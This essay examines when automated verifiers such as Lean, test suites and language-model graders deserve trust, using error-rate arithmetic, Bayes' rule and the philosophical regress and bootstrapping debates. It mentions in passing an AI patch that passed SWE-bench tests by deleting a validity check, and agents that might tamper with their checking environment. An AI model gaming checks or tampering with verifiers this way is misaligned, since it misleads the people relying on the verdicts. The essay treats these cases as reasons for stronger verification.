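# Grounds for trusting an automated verifier: track record and design

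## What an automated verifier does and what relying on it means

An automated verifier is a program that takes a candidate, such as a proof, a piece of software or an answer to a question, and accepts or rejects it. Mathematicians, programmers and AI developers use verifiers because checking by hand is slow, and sometimes because nobody can do it. Relying on a verifier means treating a candidate as right because the verifier accepted it, without checking it oneself. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong candidates, and on how anyone could know.

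Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs people write in a formal language. When a user finishes proving a theorem in the editor, two blue check marks appear beside it. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the marks mean that Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that checks every step, has accepted a proof of the theorem's statement from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports.

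A test suite does a similar job for code. Each test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects, uses tests to grade AI systems. For each task, it runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the same fault, and counts a proposed repair as correct if all the tests pass.

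A language model can also act as a verifier. It reads a question, a reference answer and a response to grade, then writes "correct" or "incorrect". Such a grader is a learned verifier because its behaviour comes from training data, whereas a proof checker follows rules that a programmer wrote.

### The terms

The producer is the person or system that supplies the candidates. A false acceptance occurs when the verifier accepts a wrong candidate, and a false rejection when it rejects a right one. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a false acceptance in SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point in the plane produced an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were 1 and 2. An AI tool called CodeStory removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary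 coordinates in that mode. The patch passed the tests, but the library now accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a false rejection in which a rule-based answer checker had 448/15625 as the correct answer and rejected the equivalent decimal, 0.028672.

A verifier is sound if it never makes a false acceptance. It can still make any number of false rejections, so a program that rejected everything would be sound but useless. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of slides on checking the output of automatic theorem provers, reverses the more common usage by calling a verifier "complete" if it finds every fault and "sound" if it finds only faults.

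The specification is the exact statement of what the verifier has to check. In Lean, it is the theorem statement with its definitions; for a repair to a program, it is usually the tests. A verdict is only about whether the work meets the specification, which may not fully capture what its author had in mind. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the tests in SWE-bench as necessary but insufficient conditions for a correct repair. The Lean Language Reference likewise distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

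A verifier's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for its verdict to be right. Lean's strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator, which builds a suspect proof in isolation and then checks it again. The Reference lists assumptions that remain even then: Lean's logic is sound, comparator's code is correct, the isolation holds, no bug affects all the checkers at once, and the person who wrote the theorem statement made no mistake. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, adds the operating system and the hardware to what must be trusted.

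### Why checking is often easier than finding

Verifiers are worth having when checking a candidate takes much less work than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of the eight queens puzzle, in which the player must place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. There are about 4.4 billion ways to place the queens and only 92 solutions, but checking one arrangement means looking at just 28 pairs of queens.

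Complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size, makes the distinction between checking a solution and finding one exact. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This definition does not guarantee a fast way to find a solution. *The Complexity of Finding Additional Solutions* (2026) points out that an instance can have many solutions that are easy to check without an efficient algorithm for selecting one. Anyone with a verifier can propose candidates and test them one by one, so *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap between checking and finding to the amount of work this search takes. Whether some cleverer method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which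 is still open.

For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) offers a general reason. When a question has many right answers, the producer needs only one and can pick an easy one, while the verifier has to judge any answer it is given, including borderline ones.

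People can also create the asymmetry by doing work in advance. Wei notes that an answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for code. This work then becomes part of the trusted base, and it may contain mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

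For learned verifiers, the advantage of checking over solving has to be measured. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three language models solve hard, open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step, while human annotators decided which steps were right. On nearly all problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that called every step wrong would also clear it on any problem where it had got fewer than half the steps right.

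Fast checking matters more as candidates become faster to produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September 2026, mathematicians had not finished their own review of the 166-page report or settled whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim.

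### How much a verdict is worth

A verifier's verdict is evidence, and its strength depends on the verifier's error rates and on the share of candidates that are right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are right, and the verifier accepts 99 of them. If it also accepts 1% of the 9,900 wrong candidates, it accepts 99 of those too. An accepted candidate is then as likely to be wrong as right, even though the verifier errs on only 1% of candidates. If it instead accepts 0.01% of the wrong candidates, about one gets through, and about 99% of the accepted candidates are right.

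The arithmetic is an instance of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted candidate is right = odds before the check × (rate of accepting right candidates ÷ rate of accepting wrong candidates)

Before the check, the odds that a candidate is right are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. A verifier with a 1% false acceptance rate multiplies these odds by 99 when it accepts a candidate, making them 1 to 1. With a 0.01% rate, it multiplies them by 9,900, making them 100 to 1. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) applies the same rule to proof checkers and test suites, assuming that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a candidate is right or wrong, not on how the producer arrived at it.

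| Right candidates among 10,000 | False acceptance rate | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | about 1 | 99% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |

The bottom row shows the effect of the starting share of correct candidates. A verifier with a 1% false acceptance rate does as well when half the candidates are correct as a verifier with a 0.01% rate does when only 1% are correct.

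The difference is large with real error rates too. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language-model grader with human raters on answers to legal questions. The grader rightly accepted 61.2% of the answers, wrongly accepted 0.9%, wrongly rejected 10.8% and rightly rejected 27.1%. Nearly 99% of the answers it accepted were right, but 72% of all the answers were right. It accepted 85% of the right answers and 3.2% of the wrong ones. If those rates held in a pool of 10,000 answers, only 100 of them right, it would accept 85 right answers and about 318 wrong ones, so only 21% of the answers it accepted would be right.

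Research mathematics provides a pool of this unfavourable kind. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind AI agent with a built-in language-model verifier, on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. The verifier passed 212 responses. Human mathematicians reached a definite judgement on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid solutions to a misread or badly stated problem, a failure of specification that checking the argument could not have caught. The verifier was useful as a filter ahead of human experts, which is how Feng and colleagues used it, but someone who relied on it outright would have been wrong on more than two thirds of the judged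 responses.

Nobody graded the problems that Aletheia's verifier turned away, so these figures give the share of accepted answers that were right, but not the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that were accepted. Counting one candidate per problem, at most 637 candidates were wrong, so the rate is above a fifth. Published figures often need this sort of conversion. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests are incorrect, extrapolating from 77 repairs they inspected by hand. This is also a share of accepted candidates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a language-model grader wrongly accepted 168 of 500 mathematics answers (33.6%) and wrongly rejected 81. Those 81 were correct, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and the grader accepted at least 40% of the wrong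 ones. A rule-based checker in the same setting wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none.

That contrast is fairly typical. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while test suites and language-model graders lean towards accepting wrong ones, though with exceptions. The two kinds of error differ in how much harm they do. In the worked example, a verifier that rejected half of the right candidates would halve the odds that an accepted candidate is right, whereas a hundredfold rise in false acceptance divides those odds by a hundred.

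A producer cannot make up for a verifier's false acceptances by trying more often. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that when a system keeps generating candidates until one passes, the verifier's false acceptances cap the system's accuracy, however much computing it uses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that for a single problem, the chance of submitting a right answer equals the chance that the verifier accepts any candidate multiplied by the share of accepted candidates that are right. More attempts raise the first factor towards one but do not change the second. The problem is worst where right answers are hard to find, because few candidates are right, and these are the tasks for which people most want a verifier. A random guess at the eight queens puzzle is right about once in 48 million times, so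 a verifier that accepted one wrong arrangement in a million would accept about 48 wrong ones for every right one.

The false acceptance rate also varies with the producer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 post-trained language models and found that the better problem solvers tended to accept wrong answers more often when the answers came from themselves or from models of the same family. A producer that searches for a verifier's errors can raise the rate further.

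### Where the figure for false acceptance comes from

In the worked example, the conclusion depends on whether the verifier accepts 1% of wrong candidates or 0.01%. Someone who cannot check the candidates cannot learn this rate from the verdicts, because a false acceptance looks the same as a correct one. They need other evidence of the rate.

Reason to trust a verifier can come from its track record, meaning how its past verdicts compare with what turned out to be true. Someone whose thermometer has agreed with other thermometers for years has this kind of reason to believe it, even without knowing how it works. Iyengar estimates verifiers' error rates in this way. He runs a small pilot, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each of a set of tasks, and compares the verdicts with labels that mark the right answers.

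A reason to trust a verifier can also come from its design. Such a reason is a design-based ground, for example a proof that the verifier's rules or code are sound. Similarly, someone who has taken a lock apart and seen that the cylinder cannot turn until every pin is at the right height has good reason to trust the lock, even without having watched anyone try a wrong key. The Lean Language Reference argues largely from design. It explains which mistakes each level of checking excludes and which assumptions remain, but gives no error rate. If every assumption holds, the false acceptance rate is zero for both familiar and unfamiliar proofs. Anyone who wants a number must judge how likely it is that an assumption fails.

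A track record, by contrast, yields a number directly, but that number describes only the candidates the verifier has already checked. Both grounds also depend on trusting something else. A long record of agreement with other verifiers counts for little if those verifiers were wrong, and an inspection of the design is only as good as the inspector's understanding of such designs.

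## The regress objection: who checks the checker

A sceptic can ask for a reason to trust whatever a track record or an inspection of the design depends on, and then for a reason to trust that reason. The regress objection turns this questioning into an argument with four premises:

1. A verifier's verdict justifies a belief only if the believer is justified in trusting the verifier.
2. The believer is justified in trusting the verifier only if a further test has shown that it works.
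3. The result of the further test counts only if the believer is already justified in trusting that test, which takes another test.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of tests, and an unfinished series gives no justification.

If all four premises are true, no verdict ever justifies belief, whether a program or a person does the testing. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, counts people, programs, oracles, communities and superintelligences as kinds of proof verifier, and the premises apply to all of them. For example, a mathematician who reads a proof checker's code line by line can also make mistakes.

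### The problem of the criterion and the experimenter's regress

The argument is a special case of the problem of the criterion, which the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus set out in about 200 AD. People who disagree about what is true need a criterion, a standard for telling true from false. If they also disagree about the criterion, they need a way to judge it. Sextus saw three possible outcomes. They can judge each criterion by another, without end. They can argue in a circle, using the criterion to support the thing that is supposed to support it. Or they can stop at some criterion and assume it, in which case an opponent can equally assume a different one. In the argument about verifiers, premise 2 rules out stopping at an assumption and the word "already" in premise 3 rules out the circle, which leaves the endless series.

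The twentieth-century philosopher Roderick Chisholm preferred to start from particular things that people plainly know and to judge any general standard by them. Someone who tests a proof checker on proofs already known to be right or wrong does much the same. Chisholm admitted that this begs the question against the sceptic, but he thought every other approach to the problem did too.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a modern case in physics. Around 1970, Joseph Weber reported that his detectors, large aluminium bars, had picked up gravitational waves far stronger than physicists expected. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector was good, physicists had to know whether there were waves to find, and to know that, they needed a good detector. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. In his account, the experiments alone could not settle the dispute,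 and the physicists ended it by arguing until they agreed on which results to believe.

Collins found no such regress among the builders of one type of laser, because anyone could see that a working laser vaporised concrete. The regress arises when people can learn the right answer only through the instrument, which is also when they most need a verifier.

Physicists tried to get around the problem by calibrating the detectors, feeding pulses of known energy into the bars to see whether they registered. Collins pointed out that this assumes the pulses affect a detector as real gravitational waves would. Anyone who tests a verifier on questions with known answers, and then relies on it for questions without them, makes a similar assumption. According to TPTP's slides on checking theorem provers, only empirical verification gets out of the "cycle of doubt". But this works only for someone who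 already trusts the known answers and thinks the new cases are like the old ones.

### De Millo, Lipton and Perlis in 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made the best-known attack on machine-checked proof in computer science. They criticised program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software meets its specification. They argued that a written proof does little by itself to convince mathematicians of a theorem. Belief grows as other people read the proof, restate it in their own terms, find new proofs, generalise the result and use it. Even then, mathematicians can be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

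De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) thought that a formal verification of a program could not be tested as mathematicians test each other's proofs, because it is long, shallow and dull, and nobody will read it. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They wrote that trusting such a machine without some real-world basis would be "blind faith".

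This comes close to premise 2, that trust in a verifier needs support from outside it, but De Millo and colleagues did not ask what would justify relying on that support. Instead, they argued that even if the verifier had worked perfectly, the programmer would not know how dependable the program was in use, or what it would do outside its limits. In the 1977 conference version of the paper, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had been more hopeful, concluding that software verification could become part of the social process that makes mathematical proofs believable.

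### The 722 manuscripts

The regress became explicit in 2026, after OpenAI published mathematics written by an unreleased model. The first release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related problems, according to Xie's survey of their ideas, *What the Machine Invented* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

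Only some of the results came with Lean proofs. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) puts the number of Lean-checked papers at 162, or 22% of the manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the repository's figure of about 42%, which is a share of the main results rather than of the manuscripts. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The same article reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found that only one had a Lean check.

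DeMillo and Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, argue that the Lean checks do not settle the matter even for the 162 papers. A mathematician who accepts them must trust the language model that produced the argument, the translation into Lean, the version of Lean that ran the check, and the engineers who wrote the kernel. The mathematician must also trust a compiler and an operating system, which Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture gives reasons to doubt. DeMillo and Lipton also cite false proofs that Lean accepted earlier in 2026. They conclude that the "infinite regress remains unbroken" and that a proof is a dogmatic assertion unless people can trace and check every link.

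The language model does not belong on DeMillo and Lipton's list. The kernel checks every step of a proof, whoever wrote it, so the model's bad reasoning cannot get a false theorem past a working kernel. The model does matter if it also writes the theorem's formal statement, or if its output exploits a bug in the checker. DeMillo and Lipton also treat the withdrawals as evidence that the automated pipeline is fragile. The withdrawals would be evidence against Lean only if Lean had accepted the withdrawn papers, and DeMillo and Lipton do not show that it did. OpenAI had also warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

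Their worry about translation has better support. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but not the written argument mathematicians have been trying to follow.

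The demand that people check every link in the chain of verification is too strong, because human mathematics doesn't meet it either. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and trust referees whose work nobody checks. DeMillo and Lipton want human readers to make the final judgment, but those readers are also fallible, so the regress gives no reason to prefer them to Lean.

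### The separate complaint about unread proofs

DeMillo and Lipton also make an argument that does not depend on the regress. Even assuming a perfect specification, a bug-free Lean and an error-free proof, they ask what use it is to know that a proof exists if nobody can read it. In their view, a proof is valuable because other people can apply its techniques elsewhere, whereas an unreadable machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information.

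This complaint is about understanding, while the regress objection is about whether to believe the theorem, and someone can accept either one and reject the other. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) makes a similar complaint without doubting the checker. It grants that the Lean proofs found by AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system for mathematics, pass an exact test, but calls the results "verified but rootless" because people cannot retrace how the system reached them.

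People who rely on a verifier usually want to know whether something is right, and they can use that knowledge without understanding why it is right. De Millo and colleagues themselves describe how programmers used the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm for years because tests and practical experience showed that it beat the plain version, although nobody could yet prove why. De Millo and Lipton's claim that an unreadable proof has a utility of effectively zero is hard to reconcile with this example.

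In the 1979 paper, however, reading also matters for belief, because readers find errors. If nobody reads the proofs, something else has to find the errors, and the regress objection applies to whatever that is.

### Stopping at default trust

One response to the regress is to deny premise 2, that trust always requires a further test. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that people are right to trust perception, memory and reasoning without first proving them reliable, since any proof would have to use those faculties. The contemporary philosopher Tyler Burge calls this kind of default right an entitlement and extends it to believing what other people say, as long as there is no particular reason for doubt.

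Premise 2 is very hard to defend as a universal rule. Someone who applied it to their own reasoning could not trust the regress argument, because following the argument takes memory and logic that they have not tested.

It is less clear that a particular program deserves default trust. Such trust is no longer justified when there is a specific reason for doubt, and there have been some for Lean, including the false proofs that DeMillo and Lipton cite. Default trust can explain why a mathematician need not test her eyesight before reading "accepted" on a screen, but she still needs a reason to think that the program displays the word only when it should.

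### Denying that reliability must be known

Reliabilists prevent the regress from starting by rejecting premise 1, that a verdict justifies a belief only if the believer is justified in trusting the verifier. In their view, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If Lean is in fact reliable, a mathematician who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is justified, even if she has never asked how anyone knows that Lean works.

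This may be the right account of justification, but it does not help her choose a verifier. Suppose one checker accepts a proof and another rejects it. Reliabilism implies that she would do well to believe the reliable one, but it does not identify which one that is. To find out, she has to look for evidence about the checkers, and the sceptic can question that evidence in turn.

### Letting fallible tests support one another

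Under premise 3, a test's result can count only if the believer is already justified in trusting the test. Probability theory gives a reason to reject this. Suppose a claim is as likely to be right as wrong, and a test is as likely to be perfect as useless. A perfect test accepts every right claim and rejects every wrong one, while a useless test accepts half of all claims at random. The test then has a 75% chance of accepting the claim if it is right (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) and a 25% chance if it is wrong (½ × 0 + ½ × ½). By Bayes' rule, an acceptance triples the odds that the claim is right, even though nobody has shown that the test works.

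Agreement between tests also raises confidence in the tests themselves. The table assumes that whether one test is useless, and what result it gives by coin flip if it is, are independent of the other tests.

| Tests that have accepted the claim | Chance that the claim is right | Chance that any one of these tests is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% |
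| 3 | 96% | 64% |

De Millo and colleagues describe mathematicians reasoning this way. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. When a third group's new proof agreed with the Americans, the Japanese group reconsidered. None of the three proofs had been beyond doubt, but the agreement between two of them made the American result more credible.

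Researchers can use programs in the same way. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many open conjectures about integer sequences language models can prove, used the checker SafeVerify and then rechecked one model's submissions with a second tool, Comparator. Comparator confirmed every proof that SafeVerify had accepted except those for five conjectures, whose Lean versions turned out to have an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of computing resources. The disagreements led the researchers to faults in both the Lean statements and SafeVerify.

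The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tests do not share their faults. If the tests are either all perfect or all copies of the same coin toss, the second and third acceptances add nothing, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 75%. TPTP's slides make a similar point, that theorem provers checking one another's work are either all wrong or all right.

The other assumption is that a test is more likely to be informative than misleading. If each test were as likely to be always wrong as always right, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 no matter how many acceptances there were. Any test used to establish this assumption would have to rely on it, so mutual support must start from a small amount of default trust.

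### Making what must be trusted smaller

Designers of proof checkers mostly accept that each check relies on another, and try to make each new thing they have to trust smaller and easier to inspect than the last. They reject the second half of premise 4, that an unfinished series of tests gives no justification. Their principle, according to TPTP's slides, is that people have more trust in a weak system that handles only small steps.

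In *OEIS Open*, for example, the language-model agents could run commands in their own Lean environment, so they might have tampered with Lean, its library or the file containing the theorem's statement. The researchers therefore took only the agents' Lean source code out of that environment and compiled it in a clean one. SafeVerify then checked every declaration in the compiled result with a fresh copy of the kernel. Accepting the result still required trust in Lean's kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between the environments, but no longer in the agents.

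This also partly answers the 1979 complaint that nobody reads verifications. People can read the checker instead, and their effort counts for every proof because the checker is always the same. De Millo and colleagues similarly recommended that ordinary software rely on general structures that many people use and examine, so that growing confidence in a structure extends to each instance of it.

Some doubt always remains. Suppose a mathematician puts the chance of a relevant kernel bug at 1%, of a failure in the surrounding tools at 1%, and of a wrong formal statement at 3%. If these are the only ways the verdict could mislead her, the chance that it does is at most their sum, 5%, whether or not the faults are related. A proof that the kernel is correct might reduce the chance of a relevant kernel bug to 0.1%. The total would then be at most 4.1%, plus any doubt about the new proof and whatever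 checked it. Further work on the kernel could remove hardly any of the remaining doubt, most of which comes from the formal statement.

Programs also help least with checking the statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how language-model agents wrote the entire Lean proof of a theorem behind a major result in quantum complexity theory. Lean checked the proof, an automatic audit confirmed that the main theorem used only three standard axioms, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched a statement fixed elsewhere. None of these checks could establish that the statement meant the same as the theorem in the original paper. To check that, the team and one of the original paper's authors read the definitions down to Lean's most basic terms. They could still have missed an error, as readers of Kempe's proof did for eleven years.

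## Can a verifier vouch for itself?

The series of tests would end early if a verifier could supply the evidence of its own reliability. Suppose a language-model grader has marked 1,000 answers that nobody else can mark. Its user counts every answer it accepted as right and every answer it rejected as wrong, and so gives the grader a score of 1,000 out of 1,000. The user learned which answers were right from the grader, so it would have received this score whatever verdicts it gave.

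Philosophers call this kind of reasoning epistemically circular. Alston examined it in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) while asking whether people can justify their trust in perception, memory and reasoning.

### Alston's track-record argument

The simplest way to argue that perception is reliable is to point to its record. For example, someone looks out of the window and believes there is a goldfinch outside, and there is one. Each premise of the argument has the form "a person formed the perceptual belief that p, and p". If 97% of a large and varied sample of such beliefs turn out true, it seems to follow by induction that perception is reliable.

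This argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. The premises are about goldfinches and trees, and none is about reliability. The difficulty is in checking that the beliefs were true. Somebody has to look to learn whether there was a goldfinch. Using a camera only postpones this, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Citing successful predictions doesn't avoid the problem either, since people also have to look to find out whether a prediction came true.

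Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are basic. Most automated verifiers are not basic, because there are other ways to check their verdicts. For example, a second program can recheck a Lean proof, and a person can regrade a sample of the answers a language model has graded. A verifier resembles a basic source only for users who have no other way to check its verdicts.

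### Roxanne and her fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the standard example of this reasoning in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She combines this belief with the reading and infers that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) continues the story for ten days. By then Roxanne believes that the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping.

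Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but they disagree about where she goes wrong. A reliabilist holds that she is justified in believing both what the gauge reads and how much fuel there is, just because her eyesight and the gauge are in fact reliable. The rest of her reasoning is deduction and induction, which are also reliable. Vogel concluded that reliabilism must be wrong.

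The final induction from ten days to a general claim is not the flaw in Roxanne's reasoning. Suppose, as Barnett does, that the gauge has five possible readings. If it gave them at random, the chance of ten correct readings in a row would be (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. So if Roxanne were entitled to believe that all ten readings were correct, she would have excellent evidence that the gauge was reliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, removes the induction by supposing that Roxanne knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She then needs to believe only one reading to conclude that the gauge is always right.

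### The problem of easy knowledge

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that many theories, including reliabilism, face a problem because they allow people to gain knowledge from a source before knowing that it is reliable. People can then use what they learn from the source to show that it is reliable. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. In a later paper, he found essentially the same problem in evidentialist theories, on which a perceptual experience is itself evidence for a belief, even if the person has no prior reason to think that perception is reliable.

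An obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that the knowledge of reliability must come first, because Roxanne could still reason as she did if people gained both kinds of knowledge at the same moment. But if the requirement applies to every source, including eyesight and memory, the regress objection returns and nobody can know anything. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

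Users of verifiers can avoid this choice by trusting their own perception and reasoning by default, but not instruments, a distinction that Barnett favours. Roxanne can then check the gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank and looking at it. Someone who uses a proof checker or a language-model grader can likewise check it with their own perception and reasoning, so a strict rule for verifiers does not make knowledge impossible.

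### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Jonathan Weisberg traces the mistake to the way Roxanne uses her evidence. His No Feedback principle, from 2010, applies when someone infers intermediate claims from the evidence and then a conclusion from those claims. If the evidence alone does not make the conclusion probable enough, the intermediate claims cannot do so either. Roxanne's evidence is a list of readings such as "full" and "¼", and the list alone gives her no reason to think the gauge is accurate. She took the risk that the gauge was wrong when she inferred the fuel levels from the readings, so she cannot use those levels to argue that the risk was small.

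Someone can make the same mistake with a source they already have good reason to trust. In an example Barnett adapts from Weisberg, Charles knows that his barometer is either perfect or right 95% of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. He should be 97.5% confident in a reading, but he treats every reading as certain. After 100 days he concludes that the barometer has been right 100 times in a row and must be perfect.

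If its errors are independent, a 95% accurate barometer has only a 0.6% chance of giving 100 correct readings in a row. Such a run would be strong evidence that the barometer is perfect if Charles had observed it. But he has observed only the readings, not whether they were correct, so the chance that the barometer is perfect stays at 50%, and the chance that all 100 readings were correct is about 50.3%. Mathematicians make the same mistake when they count every theorem a proof checker has accepted as a success for the checker, even if the checker is very good.

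In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp argue that Weisberg rejects too much and that some fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science. Scientists often use part of a theory to calculate the quantities they use to test it. Clark Glymour, who studied this practice in 1980, accepted it provided that other possible data would have counted against the hypothesis.

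Titelbaum builds his diagnosis on a similar condition. He imagines a king who has heard a rumour that Giacomo, a visiting jester, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to describe his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is true and with convincing inventions if it is false. The rumour is true, and Giacomo tells true stories all evening. The king still has no reason to believe the rumour, because he knew he would hear convincing stories either way.

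Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation. An investigation of a hypothesis is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Before it starts, the investigator has no justification for believing the hypothesis.
2. She knows in advance that it will not give her justification for believing the hypothesis false.
3. She knows in advance that if the hypothesis is true, it will give her justification for believing it.

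Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows all three together, except in a few special cases such as memory loss. A theory that lets Roxanne bootstrap allows all three, provided she knows the theory and can foresee how she will reason. The investigator's advance knowledge is essential. Someone who drills directly above an oil field is certain to strike oil, but he does not know this beforehand, so drilling is a genuine test.

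Programmers carry out a no-lose investigation if they run a program, record its outputs as the expected results, and then test the program against them, because the program will pass whether or not those outputs are right. Such tests can reveal when a later change alters the program's behaviour, but they are no evidence that the original behaviour was correct.

Barnett thinks that Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full without any reason to trust the gauge, and that circularity itself is not to blame. She would make the same mistake if she set off on a long drive because of the reading. He proposes that, in simple cases, confidence in a source's claim should equal the source's expected reliability, which is the average of its possible accuracy rates, weighted by how likely each one is. If a source is equally likely to be perfect or to be guessing between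 two answers, its expected reliability is 75%. Someone who is 75% confident in each answer has already allowed for the possibility that the source is guessing, and gains no confidence in the source by adding up its answers.

### Asking the source about itself

A source can also make a direct claim about its own reliability. Barnett calls relying on such a claim self-verification and distinguishes it from bootstrapping. His example is an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond, a visitor, asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him.

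Raymond should not believe outright an islander who says he is a knight, but the answer can be some evidence, because a fool might have said no. Suppose the islander is equally likely to be a knight or a fool, and cannot be a knave. A knight always says yes and a fool says yes half the time, so a yes raises the probability that he is a knight from 1/2 to 2/3. If he had instead said that another islander was a knight, again with even odds beforehand, Raymond should have given that claim a probability of 3/4. The islander's claim about himself is weaker evidence because whenever a fool answers wrongly about himself, he claims to be a knight.

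If knaves are possible too, a yes is no longer evidence of reliability. Suppose knights, knaves and fools are equally likely. Knights and knaves are both certain to say yes, so a yes makes each 40% likely and leaves a 20% chance that the islander is a fool. His expected reliability stays at 50%. Thomas Reid made a similar point when he called it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. A language model's assurance that it grades accurately is equally poor evidence if its training would have led a bad grader to give the same assurance.

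### Why a self-check has a likelihood ratio of 1

Bayes' rule applies to a test of the verifier as it does to a single verdict. The result multiplies the odds that the verifier works by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result if the verifier works divided by the chance of it if the verifier does not. If the result is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Repeating the test does not help, because each repeat only multiplies the odds by 1 again.

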